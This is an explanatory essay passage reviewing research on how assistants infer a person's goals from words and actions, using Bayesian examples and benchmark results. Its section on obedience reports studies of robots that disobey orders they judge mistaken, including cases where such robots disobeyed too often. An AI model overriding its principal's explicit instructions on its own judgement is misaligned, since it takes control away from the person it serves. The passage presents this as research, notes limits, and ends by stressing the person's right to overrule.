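In the first evaluation, 18 people let the software read their last 200 emails and then judged a sample of its propositions. They rated 76% as correct, including all of those with the highest confidence. The Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and truth (1 or 0), was 0.17 (lower is better). The researchers call this well calibrated, but giving every proposition a confidence of 76% would have scored 0.18. In the second evaluation, the software watched five people's screens for five days. Accuracy was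 79% and the Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 from giving every proposition 50%. The errors came mainly from too little confidence in true propositions. This is safer than too much confidence in false ones, but it makes the confidence scores a poor basis for decisions.

An assistant built on the software, called Gumbo, does use the scores to make decisions. It offers a suggestion if the expected benefit of interrupting is greater than that of staying silent, which works out as:

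p > C_FP / (B + C_FP + C_FN)

Here p is the probability that the suggestion is useful, B is its benefit, C_FP is the cost of a useless interruption, and C_FN is the cost of withholding a useful suggestion. If B, C_FP and C_FN are 5, 4 and 1, Gumbo interrupts when p is above 40%. A language model supplies all four numbers. Participants rated a quarter of the suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. Another fifth were on the right track, but Gumbo couldn't carry them out.

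The software got some propositions wrong because it treated other people's behaviour as the user's. For example, it inferred one participant's interests, with fairly high confidence, from a phishing email. The user does nothing to receive an email, so receiving one should count for much less as evidence than opening or answering it. Participants also flagged 7 of 180 propositions as violating their privacy, and one said they would never have installed the program without knowing and trusting the researcher. The study doesn't directly test the original example, because participants judged propositions and suggestions, not whether the software had understood an ambiguous request.

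Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories*, tested inferring goals from interface actions alone. They asked people and language models to write down a task from a recording of someone following written instructions for it on a website or Android phone. An answer matched if completing the task it described would always complete the original task, and vice versa. "Purchase a train ticket to Edinburgh" is therefore only a partial match for a task that specified the earliest train.

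| Share of full matches | Websites | Android |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.58 | 0.57 |

These models are now old, but the human figures show a limit that better models may not remove. If the task was to turn on the Wi-Fi and it was already on, the recording shows someone opening the settings and changing nothing. *Small Models, Big Results* (2025) makes the same point with a flight that a user might have chosen for its price or its departure time. A posterior could give weight to both motives, but the systems that Berkovitch and colleagues tested return a single description. They also receive the whole recording, including the successful end of the task, so the description comes too late to help with it.

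Other researchers use the record to predict behaviour. In an example from *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026), a user switches between a cricket match and charts from a machine-learning experiment. A prediction that the user would return to the match scored 0.72, while a prediction that they would move on to other videos scored 0.52.

Newer benchmarks come closer to testing ambiguous requests. *PersonalAlign* (2026) gives an assistant phone instructions with missing details that it could recover from the user's long-term records, and also tests whether it can anticipate routines without any instruction. *MemU-Bench* (2026) has 118 vague phone tasks based on 29 long user histories. Its main score gives less credit to an agent that succeeds by searching through one app after another. Without the history, the best system scored 16.4%. A memory method called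 AppMem raised GPT-5.5's score from 15.7% to 66.9%, but was only 9.3 points better than a plain summary of the history. Most of the improvement therefore came from having a record at all rather than from how the agent organised it.

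## What to believe when words and actions conflict

In most of the examples so far, a principal's words and actions supported each other, but people also say one thing and do another. Someone may ask for coffee and walk towards the tea, or praise healthy food and eat cake. Bayes' rule still gives an answer in these cases, but the answer can depend heavily on assumptions that made little difference when words and actions agreed.

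The human judgements from the grid puzzles don't help much here, because none of the conditions that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues varied puts the instruction in conflict with the principal's moves. Neither does any of the six puzzles they illustrate. In the closest puzzle, she asks for a yellow key while walking towards a red one, but a single plan can explain both. The close match between CLIPS and its human judges is therefore no evidence that people would agree with CLIPS about a principal whose actions contradict her words.

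### One sentence against five steps

Suppose a principal says "I'd like coffee" and then takes five steps towards the cupboard where the tea is. In this invented example, someone who wants coffee is 30 times as likely to say the sentence as someone who wants tea, and each step is twice as likely if she wants tea. The odds of coffee against tea are:

P(coffee | evidence) / P(tea | evidence) = prior odds × (words ratio)^w × (actions ratio)^a

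Each ratio is the probability of the evidence if she wants coffee divided by its probability if she wants tea. The exponents w and a are reliability weights. Both are 1 in plain Bayes' rule, and a weight of 0 makes the assistant ignore that source.

The words ratio is 30. The actions ratio is 1/2 for each step, or 1/32 for all five. With equal priors and weights of 1, the odds are 30 to 32, so the model gives tea a probability of 52%. This rises to 68% after six steps and 97% after ten.

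When someone has taken five steps towards a cupboard, a sixth adds little evidence about her goal, because she will usually keep walking. The model still gives the sixth step full weight, because the Boltzmann formula treats every step as a new decision. Under this formula, if she wanted coffee, ten steps in the wrong direction would have to be ten separate mistakes. Her sentence, spoken once, counts as one observation. If her words and actions keep disagreeing, whichever produces more observations eventually determines the model's conclusion, whether or not it is more trustworthy.

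### Setting the weights in advance

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a way to derive reliability weights. They treat every sign of what a person wants as a choice from a set of options. She may choose between two movements that a robot shows her, push its arm aside, switch it off, or choose one sentence from all those she could have said. The Boltzmann formula gives the probability of each option, using the value of the robot behaviour that the option stands for instead of the cost of an action. A sentence stands for all the behaviours that fit it, so the value of "Avoid the rug" is the average over every route that stays off the rug. Jeon and colleagues note that for language this is equivalent to the rational speech acts model.

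Bayesian inference can combine several signals by multiplying their probabilities, assuming that the signals are independent given the reward. Each signal has its own β, which acts as a reliability weight. Suppose that at each step the principal can move towards the tea cupboard or away from it, and that at β = 1 a step towards it is twice as likely if she wants tea as if she has the other goal. At β = 2 it is four times as likely, and at β = 0.5 about 1.4 times. The ratio is exactly 2 to the power β only because the two goals mirror each other, which makes the sum in the formula's denominator the same for both. In general the sums differ, and β acts only roughly as an exponent.

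*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies the framework to six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons and corrections.

The simplest policy is for a designer to fix the weights in advance. At half weight, the five steps favour tea by only about 5.7 to 1, and coffee leads with 84%. But a lower weight only delays the problem, because after ten steps the ratio is back at 32 to 1 and tea leads again. At quarter weight, the same happens after twenty steps. At a weight of 0, her steps can never outweigh the sentence, but the assistant can't use her route to work out which of two red keys she means.

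### Learning the weights from data

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, observed that earlier work usually set the rationality level β to 1 or used one value for every kind of feedback. They instead estimated β from behaviour. A person first pursues a reward function that the researchers have given her. Because the program knows this function, it can find the β that makes her behaviour most probable. It then uses this β to infer a reward function it doesn't know.

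They tested this on a ten-by-ten grid with squares of four colours, where a reward function sets the value of landing on each colour. Simulated people gave feedback by demonstrating a route, choosing the better of two routes, or stopping a robot partway along its route. They gave feedback five times for each of four known reward functions, and then five times for the unknown one. When the simulated people were careless, inferences with the fitted β were much better than with the default of 1, and nearly the same as with the true β.

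Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose the principal in the coffee example wanders so much that each step favours tea by only 1.4 to 1. Together, the five steps then favour tea by 5.7 to 1, and coffee should have a probability of 84%. An assistant that assumes 2 to 1 per step gives coffee only 48%. Ghosal and colleagues prove that if a person never makes mistakes, the true reward remains among the best explanations of her behaviour however low the assumed β. In that case, underestimating β only makes the assistant less confident than it could be.

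However, the advice to err on the low side when setting β considers only one source at a time. When words and actions disagree, lowering β for the actions gives the words more influence. Lowering both by the same factor keeps the same goal most probable but moves the probabilities closer to even. Erring low therefore makes an assistant more cautious, but it doesn't settle which source to believe. A β that is too low can also do damage. In one simulation, people were very reliable at comparing routes (β = 10) and poor at demonstrating them (β = 0.1). A program that assumed β = 1 for everything chose worse questions to ask, because it treated comparisons as no more reliable than demonstrations.

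In a later study, seven people each gave 25 demonstrations and 25 comparisons, spread over five reward functions. The program used four of these functions to fit β and the fifth to test it. Fitting β improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02) and from a mixture in which the program chose the kind of feedback (p = 0.0001), but made no clear difference to inference from comparisons (p = 0.34). The researchers had deliberately made demonstrations hard by having the marker move six times a second and slide onwards if the person didn't press a key. The study therefore shows that fitting helps when one kind of feedback is much less reliable than another, but not how often such a difference in reliability occurs.

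Ghosal and colleagues did not test language. A designer could calibrate words in the same way, by telling people which drink to want and recording what they say and where they walk. But people with assigned goals have no reason to be polite or to impress anyone. Outside the experiment, a guest might ask for coffee because her host has just made a pot, even though she would prefer another drink. Giving her words a low β would treat them as random, when she chose them carefully to be polite.

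An assistant can also estimate β as it watches, as CLIPS does for the principal's moves. Suppose it starts with a 20% probability that the coffee drinker is wandering at random, so that her steps carry no information about her goal. After five steps, the probability of coffee is 72%, because her odd route is evidence that she is wandering. After ten steps it falls to 31%, because a random wanderer would rarely walk ten steps in a straight line.

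A low β describes scattered mistakes, but people are often consistently wrong. Ghosal and colleagues simulated several systematic biases. Fitting β worked well for simulated people who were both short-sighted and too focused on the best moment of a route. It reduced regret from 0.37 to 0.11, compared with 0.05 for a program that knew the biases exactly, where 0 means behaviour as good as the true reward would produce and 1 means behaviour no better than random. But fitting β didn't help with people who overestimated their chances of a good outcome, and a principal who confidently walks to the wrong cupboard is more like them than like someone wandering around.

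### Keeping both readings open

*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. A program that learns from language may infer with confidence that she prefers toast, and one that learns from choices may infer with equal confidence that she prefers cake, so at least one of them is wrong. Alice may have mentioned toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat better but give in to cake. Every possible preference fits either her words or her choices very badly, so if an assistant simply multiplies the likelihoods, the result depends on which of two tiny numbers is larger.

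One common shortcut treats each source as the true preference plus Gaussian noise of a fixed size. The posterior is then centred on the average of the two, and its width doesn't depend on how far apart they are. The assistant is therefore as confident when the sources contradict each other as when they agree.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe a traveller, Alice, who can fly for $1 in nine hours, $2 in five, $6 in two or $9 in one. She says she wants the shortest flight, but has usually chosen cheap ones. They represent her statement by weights of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour, and her past choices by −9 per dollar and −1 per hour. Her statement favours the $9 flight and her choices favour the $1 flight. An assistant that averages the weights gets −5 per dollar and −5 per hour, so it books the $2 flight without asking her. This might be the right compromise, but the $6 flight would be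 best if an hour were worth two dollars to her. Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend that the assistant keep all four flights open and ask.

Their method for doing this is Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), which builds a distribution of reward functions from two conflicting ones:

1. Draw a proportion b at random between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of behaviours, with a share b pursuing the first reward function and the rest pursuing the second.
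3. Use inverse reinforcement learning to find one reward function that explains the whole set.
4. Repeat many times.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that pursuing any reward function in this distribution is never worse, on average, than pursuing the worse of the two original ones. No method could guarantee more without knowing which source is wrong. Where the two sources lead to the same behaviour, every reward function in the distribution leads to it too. A variant, MIRD-IF, allows for a source that is right about some features and wrong about others.

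The researchers tested these methods in a simulated kitchen. Flour can become pasta or dough, dough can become cake or toast, and no step is reversible. One source valued cake at 3 and the other valued toast at 3, while both valued pasta at 1. The simulated cook was penalised for any action that reduced its ability to satisfy other reward functions in the distribution. When it added the two sources' rewards together, it made cake or toast straight away. With MIRD it made dough and stopped, since dough could still become either cake or toast. With MIRD-IF it left the flour alone, because both sources might be wrong about Alice's favourite but right about pasta. Which result is best depends on how much the designer distrusts the sources. No people took part, and the researchers wrote most of the reward functions by hand, so the experiment illustrates the trade-off but can't show how often people's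 statements and choices conflict.

In the coffee example, the equivalent of making dough is boiling water, since both drinks need it. An assistant could arrive at this choice by estimating her goal separately from her words and from her steps, then averaging the two estimates. Her words alone give coffee 97% and her five steps alone give it 3%, so the average is 50%. After ten steps it is still 48%, so a longer walk barely changes the average. But when the water boils, the assistant still has to ask her or choose a drink.

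### Explaining the conflict

None of these policies accounts for why she is walking towards the tea. Suppose the assistant adds a third hypothesis, that she wants coffee and thinks it is in that cupboard, and gives it a prior of 5%. The other two hypotheses then have priors of 47.5% each.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Relative likelihood of her words | Relative likelihood of five steps | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
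| Wants coffee and knows where it is | 47.5% | 30 | 1 | 18% |
| Wants tea | 47.5% | 1 | 32 | 20% |
| Wants coffee but has the wrong cupboard | 5% | 30 | 32 | 62% |

The hypothesis that she wants coffee but has the wrong cupboard in mind was the least likely beforehand. It is now the most likely, because it is the only one that makes both her words and her steps probable. The total probability that she wants coffee is about 80%. It stays above 75% however far she walks, because someone who wants tea would walk the same way as someone who is mistaken about the cupboard.

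The result depends heavily on the 5% chance of a mistake. If she is in her own kitchen and that chance is 0.5%, coffee gets only 55%. If she is visiting someone else's house for the first time and the chance is 20%, coffee gets 94%. The result depends even more on the choice of explanation. She may have changed her mind, as the dots in Baker and colleagues' mazes could. If she has a 5% chance of switching drinks at each step, tea rises to 78% after five steps, because she may have switched since she spoke.

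| How the assistant treats the conflict | Probability of coffee after five steps | After ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule with both weights at 1 | 48% | 3% |
| Steps at half weight | 84% | 48% |
| 20% chance that she wanders at random | 72% | 31% |
| Average of two separate opinions | 50% | 48% |
| 5% chance that she has the wrong cupboard | 80% | 76% |
| 5% chance at each step that she changes her mind | 22% | 6% |

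The last two rows have the same sentence and the same steps but opposite conclusions. An assistant should therefore consider both explanations, and her next action will often show which is right. If she has the wrong cupboard, she will open it, find no coffee and look elsewhere, but if she has changed her mind, she will take out the tea.

Other conflicts may disappear once the assistant has a better description of the situation. If an open dishwasher blocks the direct way to the coffee, she has to go round it, and her first steps may lead towards the tea. These steps seem to conflict with her words only if the assistant assumes she could have walked straight to the coffee. Jeon and colleagues warn that an assistant can be wrong about the options a person was choosing from, because it usually has to guess them.

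Conflicts are harder to interpret when someone doesn't live up to a stated ideal, because further observation may not help. If Alice says she wants to give up cake but keeps eating it, she may prefer cake, or she may want to give it up and keep failing. Both explanations predict that she will eat the next slice. Even an assistant that knew which was true would have to decide whether to help with her diet or bring her cake, and probabilities can't determine that choice.

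Speech and gesture can conflict in the same way. Say a person asks for "the blue one" while her arm appears to point 1° from a green mug and 19° from the blue one. With a pointing error of 5°, the Gaussian formula makes the gesture about 1,300 times as likely if she wants the green mug, so her words have little effect on the inference. But the measurement may be wrong, as it sometimes was in Whitney and colleagues' trials with the Baxter robot. If the model allows a 10% chance that the measured direction is unrelated to the request and could lie anywhere in a half circle, the ratio drops to about 117 to 1. A more specific description, such as the name printed on the mug, could then outweigh the gesture.

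Jeon and colleagues suggest that the kind of signal a person chooses to send is also a clue. Someone who switches a robot off when she could have corrected it shows how bad she thought its behaviour was. Similarly, a principal who says "I'd like coffee" when she is halfway to the tea cupboard may have realised that her route was misleading. CLIPS does not use this clue.

The main objection to modelling the causes of the conflict is that nobody can list them all. Krasheninnikov and colleagues accept that better models of human bias would reduce the conflict, but they think a perfect model would be very hard to achieve, so they prefer a method that tolerates errors. An assistant can combine the two approaches by modelling the few causes it understands and reserving some probability for its whole account being wrong.

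### When to follow the order anyway

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compared a robot that always follows orders with one that does what it thinks the person would prefer. The person gives an order in every round, and the second robot infers her preferences from all her orders so far. It doesn't observe anything else she does, so the conflict is between her latest order and the pattern of the earlier ones.

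Milli and colleagues prove that if a robot's model is correct, acting on the average of its posterior never does worse, in expectation, than obeying, and does better if the person sometimes gives poor orders. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features, the robot gained more reward and obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best. When the person was more erratic, the robot could eventually gain more by disobeying, but it took longer to learn because the orders were less informative.

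The result can reverse when the model lacks something the person cares about. Suppose a robot assumes that people always prefer either larger cups or smaller ones. Under that assumption, a medium cup is never the best choice, so the robot treats every order for one as a mistake and brings a small or a large. In the simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than an obedient robot. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than an obedient robot. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should give a robot too many features rather than too few.

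They also found a way for a robot to detect that its model of a person's preferences is missing a feature. The robot obeys the first ten orders. For each one, it works out which preferences would make that order most likely, and checks whether it would have chosen the same action given those preferences. With the right features, the two actions should nearly always match. If they often don't, as with someone who keeps ordering medium cups, the robot goes on obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the original when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't. The check has to use the most likely preferences without a prior, because a prior could make the robot reject a sensible first order.

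A robot of this kind also takes the same actions when it has the wrong β, which seems to contradict Ghosal and colleagues. The two papers describe preferences differently. Milli and colleagues let the weights take any size, so a wrong β only scales them all by the same factor, and the best action stays the same. Ghosal and colleagues fix the overall size of the weights, so rescaling can't compensate for an error in β. With two sources of different reliability, a single rescaling can't correct both errors, so β should matter when words and actions conflict.

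A command can also carry authority that a prediction lacks, depending on who gives it. As Milli and colleagues point out, a self-driving car should let its owner take over if it is going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) argues that a machine able to refuse a command needs a chain of command through which the user can override its objection. *When Robots Say No* (2025) examines how people react to refusals. In one scenario, a supervisor orders a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity, and the robot complies, refuses and says it is worried, or refuses and offers to bring a dolly. Participants rate each response for qualities such as appropriateness and trust. An unsafe order gives the robot a reason to refuse even if it understands the order perfectly, and that reason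 is much stronger than an assistant's suspicion that its principal would rather have tea.

Authority can change the penalty for acting on a belief without changing the belief itself. Suppose the penalty for bringing the wrong drink is 1 if it is the drink she asked for and 3 if it is not. Bringing coffee then has an expected penalty of 1 × P(tea), and bringing tea has an expected penalty of 3 × P(coffee), so tea is the better choice only when its probability is above 75%. The probability of tea is 52% after five steps and 68% after six, so the assistant still brings coffee. After ten steps, the plain version of Bayes' rule gives tea 97%, so the assistant would bring tea, and the larger penalty no longer protects her if the model is overconfident. She needs a way to overrule it, so if she says "No, I asked for coffee", the assistant should bring coffee whatever probability it has calculated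 for tea.

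## Asking a large language model directly

CLIPS uses a language model only to score the principal's sentence, and uses a planner and Bayes' rule for the rest. An alternative is to describe the scene to a capable language model, add what the principal has done and said, and ask what she wants. This requires no PDDL, list of goals or value for β. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tried it on their grid puzzles with GPT-4V in 2023, the model gave the true gem barely more probability than chance, but language models have improved a great deal since then.

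A language model can also take over some of the calculation. Suppose that, on the invented map with two red keys, the principal takes two steps to the right and says "Pass me the red key." Researchers have used language models in three ways on problems like this:

- **Direct prompting:** the model receives the map, the steps and the sentence, and names the goal.
- **Estimating probabilities:** the model estimates how likely those steps and words would be for each gem, and ordinary code combines the estimates with Bayes' rule.
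- **Writing the world model:** the model translates a description of the puzzle into formal rules and a list of possible goals, and a separate program does the planning and the inference.

CLIPS uses the second method for the words only, and BALI mostly uses direct prompting.

### Naming the goal outright

In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) tested direct prompting in four standard planning domains, including block stacking and package delivery. They gave each model the PDDL description, a list of candidate goals and some of the actions in a plan, in order but with gaps. The model had to give every goal a probability and return the most likely one, or several if they tied. The actions were the only evidence of the goal, since the problems included no speech.

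The comparison method counts landmarks, which are actions that anyone pursuing a given goal must take, and does not use Bayesian inference. In one-player Doors, Keys and Gems, someone who wants a gem behind a single red door must pick up a red key, unlock the door and pick up the gem. If there is only one red key, taking it completes one of these three landmarks, so that gem scores 1/3, while a gem in the open stays at 0. The method picks the goal with the highest score.

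The table gives the percentage of problems in which the returned goals included the true one.

| Share of the plan's actions shown | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark counting | 44.8 | 69.0 | 98.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3 | 76.7 | 96.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3 | 45.5 | 78.5 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3 | 36.4 | 44.8 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0 | 6.8 | 24.5 |

The first column overstates how well GPT-OSS, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, did, because it returned 4.9 goals on average while landmark counting returned 1.3. Given the whole plan, the top three methods all returned just over one goal, so the last column compares them fairly. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's frontier model at the time of the experiments, still missed the true goal in more than a fifth of the problems. GPT-4o did no better with the whole plan than with a tenth of it, as if it were judging only which goals sounded plausible. Qwen usually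 returned no goal at all, so we can learn little from its scores about how it reasons.

Surprisingly, a small open model beat GPT-5.4. The models had to give their scores before explaining them, so the explanation couldn't improve the scores. GPT-5.4 may also have reasoned less before answering, since it took about 16 seconds per problem and GPT-OSS took about 100, though they ran on different hardware. A prompt that let the models reason first might have narrowed the gap.

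### Asking for one probability at a time

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) describes a method called LAIP, in which a language model proposes hypotheses about what a person likes. Before each step, the model considers the situation from that person's point of view and estimates how likely each possible action would be under each hypothesis. When the person acts, a few lines of code apply Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hypothesis.

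In the first test, someone is choosing between a Chinese, a Mexican and a Japanese restaurant. She can see from the start that the Chinese one is open, but has to walk further to find out whether the Japanese one is. She walks far enough to see that it is closed, then turns back and eats at the Chinese restaurant. She probably likes Japanese food best and Chinese second. LAIP, using GPT-4o, gave this hypothesis a probability of 48.4%. GPT-4o without the method gave it 1.2%, which is worse than giving each of the 20 hypotheses an equal 5%. Two other prompting methods became more confident that she preferred Chinese food, because she ended up at the Chinese restaurant.

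A second experiment with seven language models compared a version in which code multiplied the estimated probabilities with one in which the language model did. Code was much better for small models such as Gemma 2 but made no difference for GPT-4o. Part of the advantage therefore came from weak models not having to do the arithmetic, and that part disappears as models improve. Keeping the steps separate still mattered, since none of the models' direct answers correlated significantly with those of an ideal Bayesian observer, while LAIP with GPT-4o reached a correlation of 0.94.

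LAIP can also work without a fixed list of actions. In one example, Carol wants to book a restaurant for her colleague Alice's birthday and has seen Alice choose four meals. Circumstances such as illness or limited availability forced three of the choices. LAIP gave 37.1% of the probability to Alice's two true preferences, Thai and Indian food. Direct prompting gave them 4.7% and put 62.2% on plain or comfort food. This was a single story and Alice was a language model, but it illustrates how the likelihood accounts for circumstances. If Alice would have eaten soup that day whatever she liked, eating it is no evidence about her tastes.

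### MMToM-QA

Jin and colleagues published MMToM-QA, the best-known benchmark for this kind of method, in 2024. It has 134 videos of a person searching a simulated apartment for household objects, with about 36 actions in each, and 600 questions, half about the person's beliefs and half about her goals. Each question offers two answers, so guessing scores 50%. The person doesn't ask for anything, and the accompanying text describes the scene and her actions.

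These are the percentages of correct answers from the text alone:

| | Goal questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.0 | 48.0 |
| o3-mini | 46.8 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.4 | 61.5 |
| BIP-ALM | 61.7 | 71.7 |
| LAIP with GPT-4 | 67.5 | – |
| Scalable Bayesian planner | 72.9 | 77.8 |
| People | 74.0 | 82.5 |

BIP-ALM is Jin and colleagues' inverse-planning system, in which a language model trained for the task estimates how likely each action is. LAIP used GPT-4 without extra training and scored nearly twice as high on the goal questions as GPT-4 alone. Most of the gain came from questions in which the person's beliefs change during the search, where LAIP answered 80.4% correctly and GPT-4 alone 2.7%. A score so far below 50% means that GPT-4 consistently chose the wrong answer. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering,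 did about as well as guessing on the goal questions.

The planner in the table comes from Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*. They wanted the general knowledge of a very large language model without the expense of training it for the task, so they trained a small one and used it to adjust the large one's estimates:

adjusted probability ∝ large model × (trained small model / untrained small model)

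Suppose the large model gives "open the fridge" a probability of 0.10, and training has doubled the small model's estimate, from 0.15 to 0.30. The large model's estimate then also doubles, to 0.20 before rescaling. The planner multiplies these adjusted estimates across the person's actions, along with estimates of how her beliefs change, and picks the more probable answer.

With both video and text, the planner answered 81.3% of all questions correctly, compared with 76.7% for the best version of BIP-ALM, 44.0% for GPT-4V and 93.0% for people. When Zhang and colleagues ran Bayesian inference with the large model's unadjusted estimates, it scored 69.4% overall and only 21.3% on the questions about changing beliefs, compared with about 76% on those questions after adjustment. Bayesian inference gives poor answers when the likelihoods are poor, so much of the planner's lead over the reasoning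 models came from training on 1,000 videos from the same simulator. The training carried over to stories set in other places, such as a medieval castle or outer space, where the planner still scored about 80%.

These methods assume that someone has already decided which hidden variables matter. For example, a model of a person searching closed cupboards needs to represent their beliefs separately, which is unnecessary if the person can see the whole room. *AutoToM* (2025) automates this decision, so nobody has to list the possible goals or beliefs in advance. A language model proposes the hidden variables and relevant time steps, and the program uses them to run Bayesian inverse planning. The language model then revises its proposal based on the result to try to reach a confident answer.

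*MuMA-ToM*, a 2025 benchmark by Shi and colleagues, comes closer to the problem of ambiguous commands. Its scenes show people interacting in a household, and the evidence includes both what they say to each other and what they do. Like Jin and colleagues, Shi and colleagues turn the video into a list of symbolic actions before doing Bayesian inference. The questions are about people's goals and beliefs, though, and don't require a system to carry out a request.

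### LIRAS: writing the world model

LAIP and the scalable planner rely on a language model's judgement of what someone would probably do, without ever computing a route. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, instead have the language model write the description that a planner needs. Their system, LIRAS, receives a puzzle's instructions in English, a series of images and a question.

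First, the language model translates the instructions into a PDDL domain. For example, if the instructions for Doors, Keys and Gems say that keys are reusable, the model only needs to leave out the effect that uses up a key. If the code is invalid, the program discards it and prompts the model again.

The language model then describes which goals the player might have, how much she might value each one, how much effort each action might take and what she can see. Every possibility starts with the same probability. If she can see everything, the program doesn't model her beliefs separately.

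Vision-language models are unreliable at reading a whole map, so LIRAS next processes the images one grid cell at a time, asking the model what is in each cell and writing the answer as PDDL. It infers the player's actions without asking the model, by comparing successive images and finding the action that would turn one into the next. For example, if the player is one square further right in the second image, she must have stepped right.

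From there, a program called SIAM does the rest without a language model. It applies this formula to the player's hidden state m, which can include her goal, her beliefs, and her rewards and costs:

P(m₀ … m_T | states, actions) ∝ P(m₀) × ∏ P(mₜ | mₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁) × P(aₜ | mₜ, sₜ₋₁)

The first factor is the prior. The second describes how the player's state changes as she sees more of the scene. The third is the Boltzmann formula, with a planner supplying the value of each action. None of these factors represents anything the player says. LIRAS uses language to learn how the world works, while CLIPS uses it as evidence about what the principal wants.

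Ying and colleagues compared LIRAS's answers with people's in two classic experiments. In one, a student walks around a campus looking for a lunch truck, and people judge which truck she likes and where she thinks each one is. In the other, an astronaut crosses coloured terrain to collect packages, and people judge how tiring each terrain is and how much she values each package. The researchers also used five versions of Doors, Keys and Gems, with about 20 people judging each. LIRAS ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small, cheap model. These are the correlations with people's average judgements:

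| | LIRAS | Same symbols, no inference engine | o3, asked directly | One half of the people against the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunch trucks: beliefs | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.52 | – |
| Lunch trucks: desires | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.45 | – |
| Astronaut: rewards | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.33 | – |
| Astronaut: costs | 0.75 | −0.08 | 0.80 | – |
| Puzzle, usual rules | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Puzzle, two keys per door | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
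| Puzzle, reusable keys | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Puzzle, keys fit another colour | 0.74 | −0.11 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Puzzle, two players | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

LIRAS did much better than o3, OpenAI's reasoning model, on beliefs, desires and rewards, and probably better on reusable keys. The two were about equal on the other five measures. In the two-player puzzle, the setting closest to CLIPS, o3 scored 0.03 higher, which is not a meaningful difference. Both agreed with the participants' average judgement better than one half of the participants agreed with the other half.

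In one reusable-key puzzle, o3 did not account for the change of rules. The player walks up and then turns right, towards a distant blue key. Under the usual rules, people and LIRAS rated gem B as her most likely goal, because the other gems had closer keys. When keys became reusable, the distant key could open both doors on the way to gem A, so people and LIRAS rated A and B about equally likely. The models that answered directly rated only B as likely. Even where o3's ratings resembled people's, its justifications contained factual mistakes.

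The ablation in the second column is the most informative comparison. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the same symbolic description of the puzzle and the player, then answered the question itself. It did about as badly as when it saw only the original images and text, so misreading the images can't fully explain its failure. But this shows only that a small model is bad at inference over symbols. Nobody gave LIRAS's symbols to o3, so the comparison doesn't show whether a strong model would still need the inference engine. Gusmão and colleagues came closest to testing this. They gave their models PDDL, and GPT-5.4 still did much worse than landmark counting.

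The choice of tasks also favours LIRAS. Cognitive scientists had already explained the two classic experiments with hand-written inverse-planning models, so a system that rebuilds such a model should fit the data well. The main achievement of LIRAS is that a language model wrote the models from the instructions, with the same general prompt for every task.

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related system that infers programs instead of goals. A language model writes many short Python programs that might explain someone's behaviour, such as "carry toys to the chairs", and the system weights them using Bayes' rule. Each program gives the action it predicts a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the other actions. With five possible actions and an ε of 0.1, each correct prediction favours a program by 36 to 1 over a rival that predicted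 something else. Jha and colleagues report that the system predicts the next action up to 50% more accurately than their baselines, which included AutoToM and direct prompting. But the models prompted directly had only 8 or 16 billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't show how a frontier model would have done.

### Requests that depend on actions

HandMeThat, the benchmark that Wan, Wu and colleagues used for FISER, involves requests, unlike the direct comparisons so far. In one of their examples, a person tidying a room has been putting books into a box and says "Could you pass that from the sofa?" If there is a book on the sofa, she probably wants it.

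The benchmark has four levels. At level 1 the request is clear, and at level 2 the person's earlier actions make clear what she means. Level 3 also requires reasoning about why she chose those words. For example, if the only coat in the room is on the sofa, she wouldn't need to say "from the sofa" to ask for it, so "that" more likely refers to one of several books. At level 4 the request remains ambiguous even with all the evidence. The assistant gets one attempt, and the table gives its success rate in percent.

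| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 80 | 40 | 30 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, asked for actions | 72 | 16 | 5 | 9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, with advice about the task | 82 | 25 | 13 | 9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, inferring the intention first | 80 | 36 | 18 | 17 |
| Small trained network | 78 | 55 | 36 | 38 |
| Small trained network, inferring the intention first | 89 | 74 | 52 | 43 |

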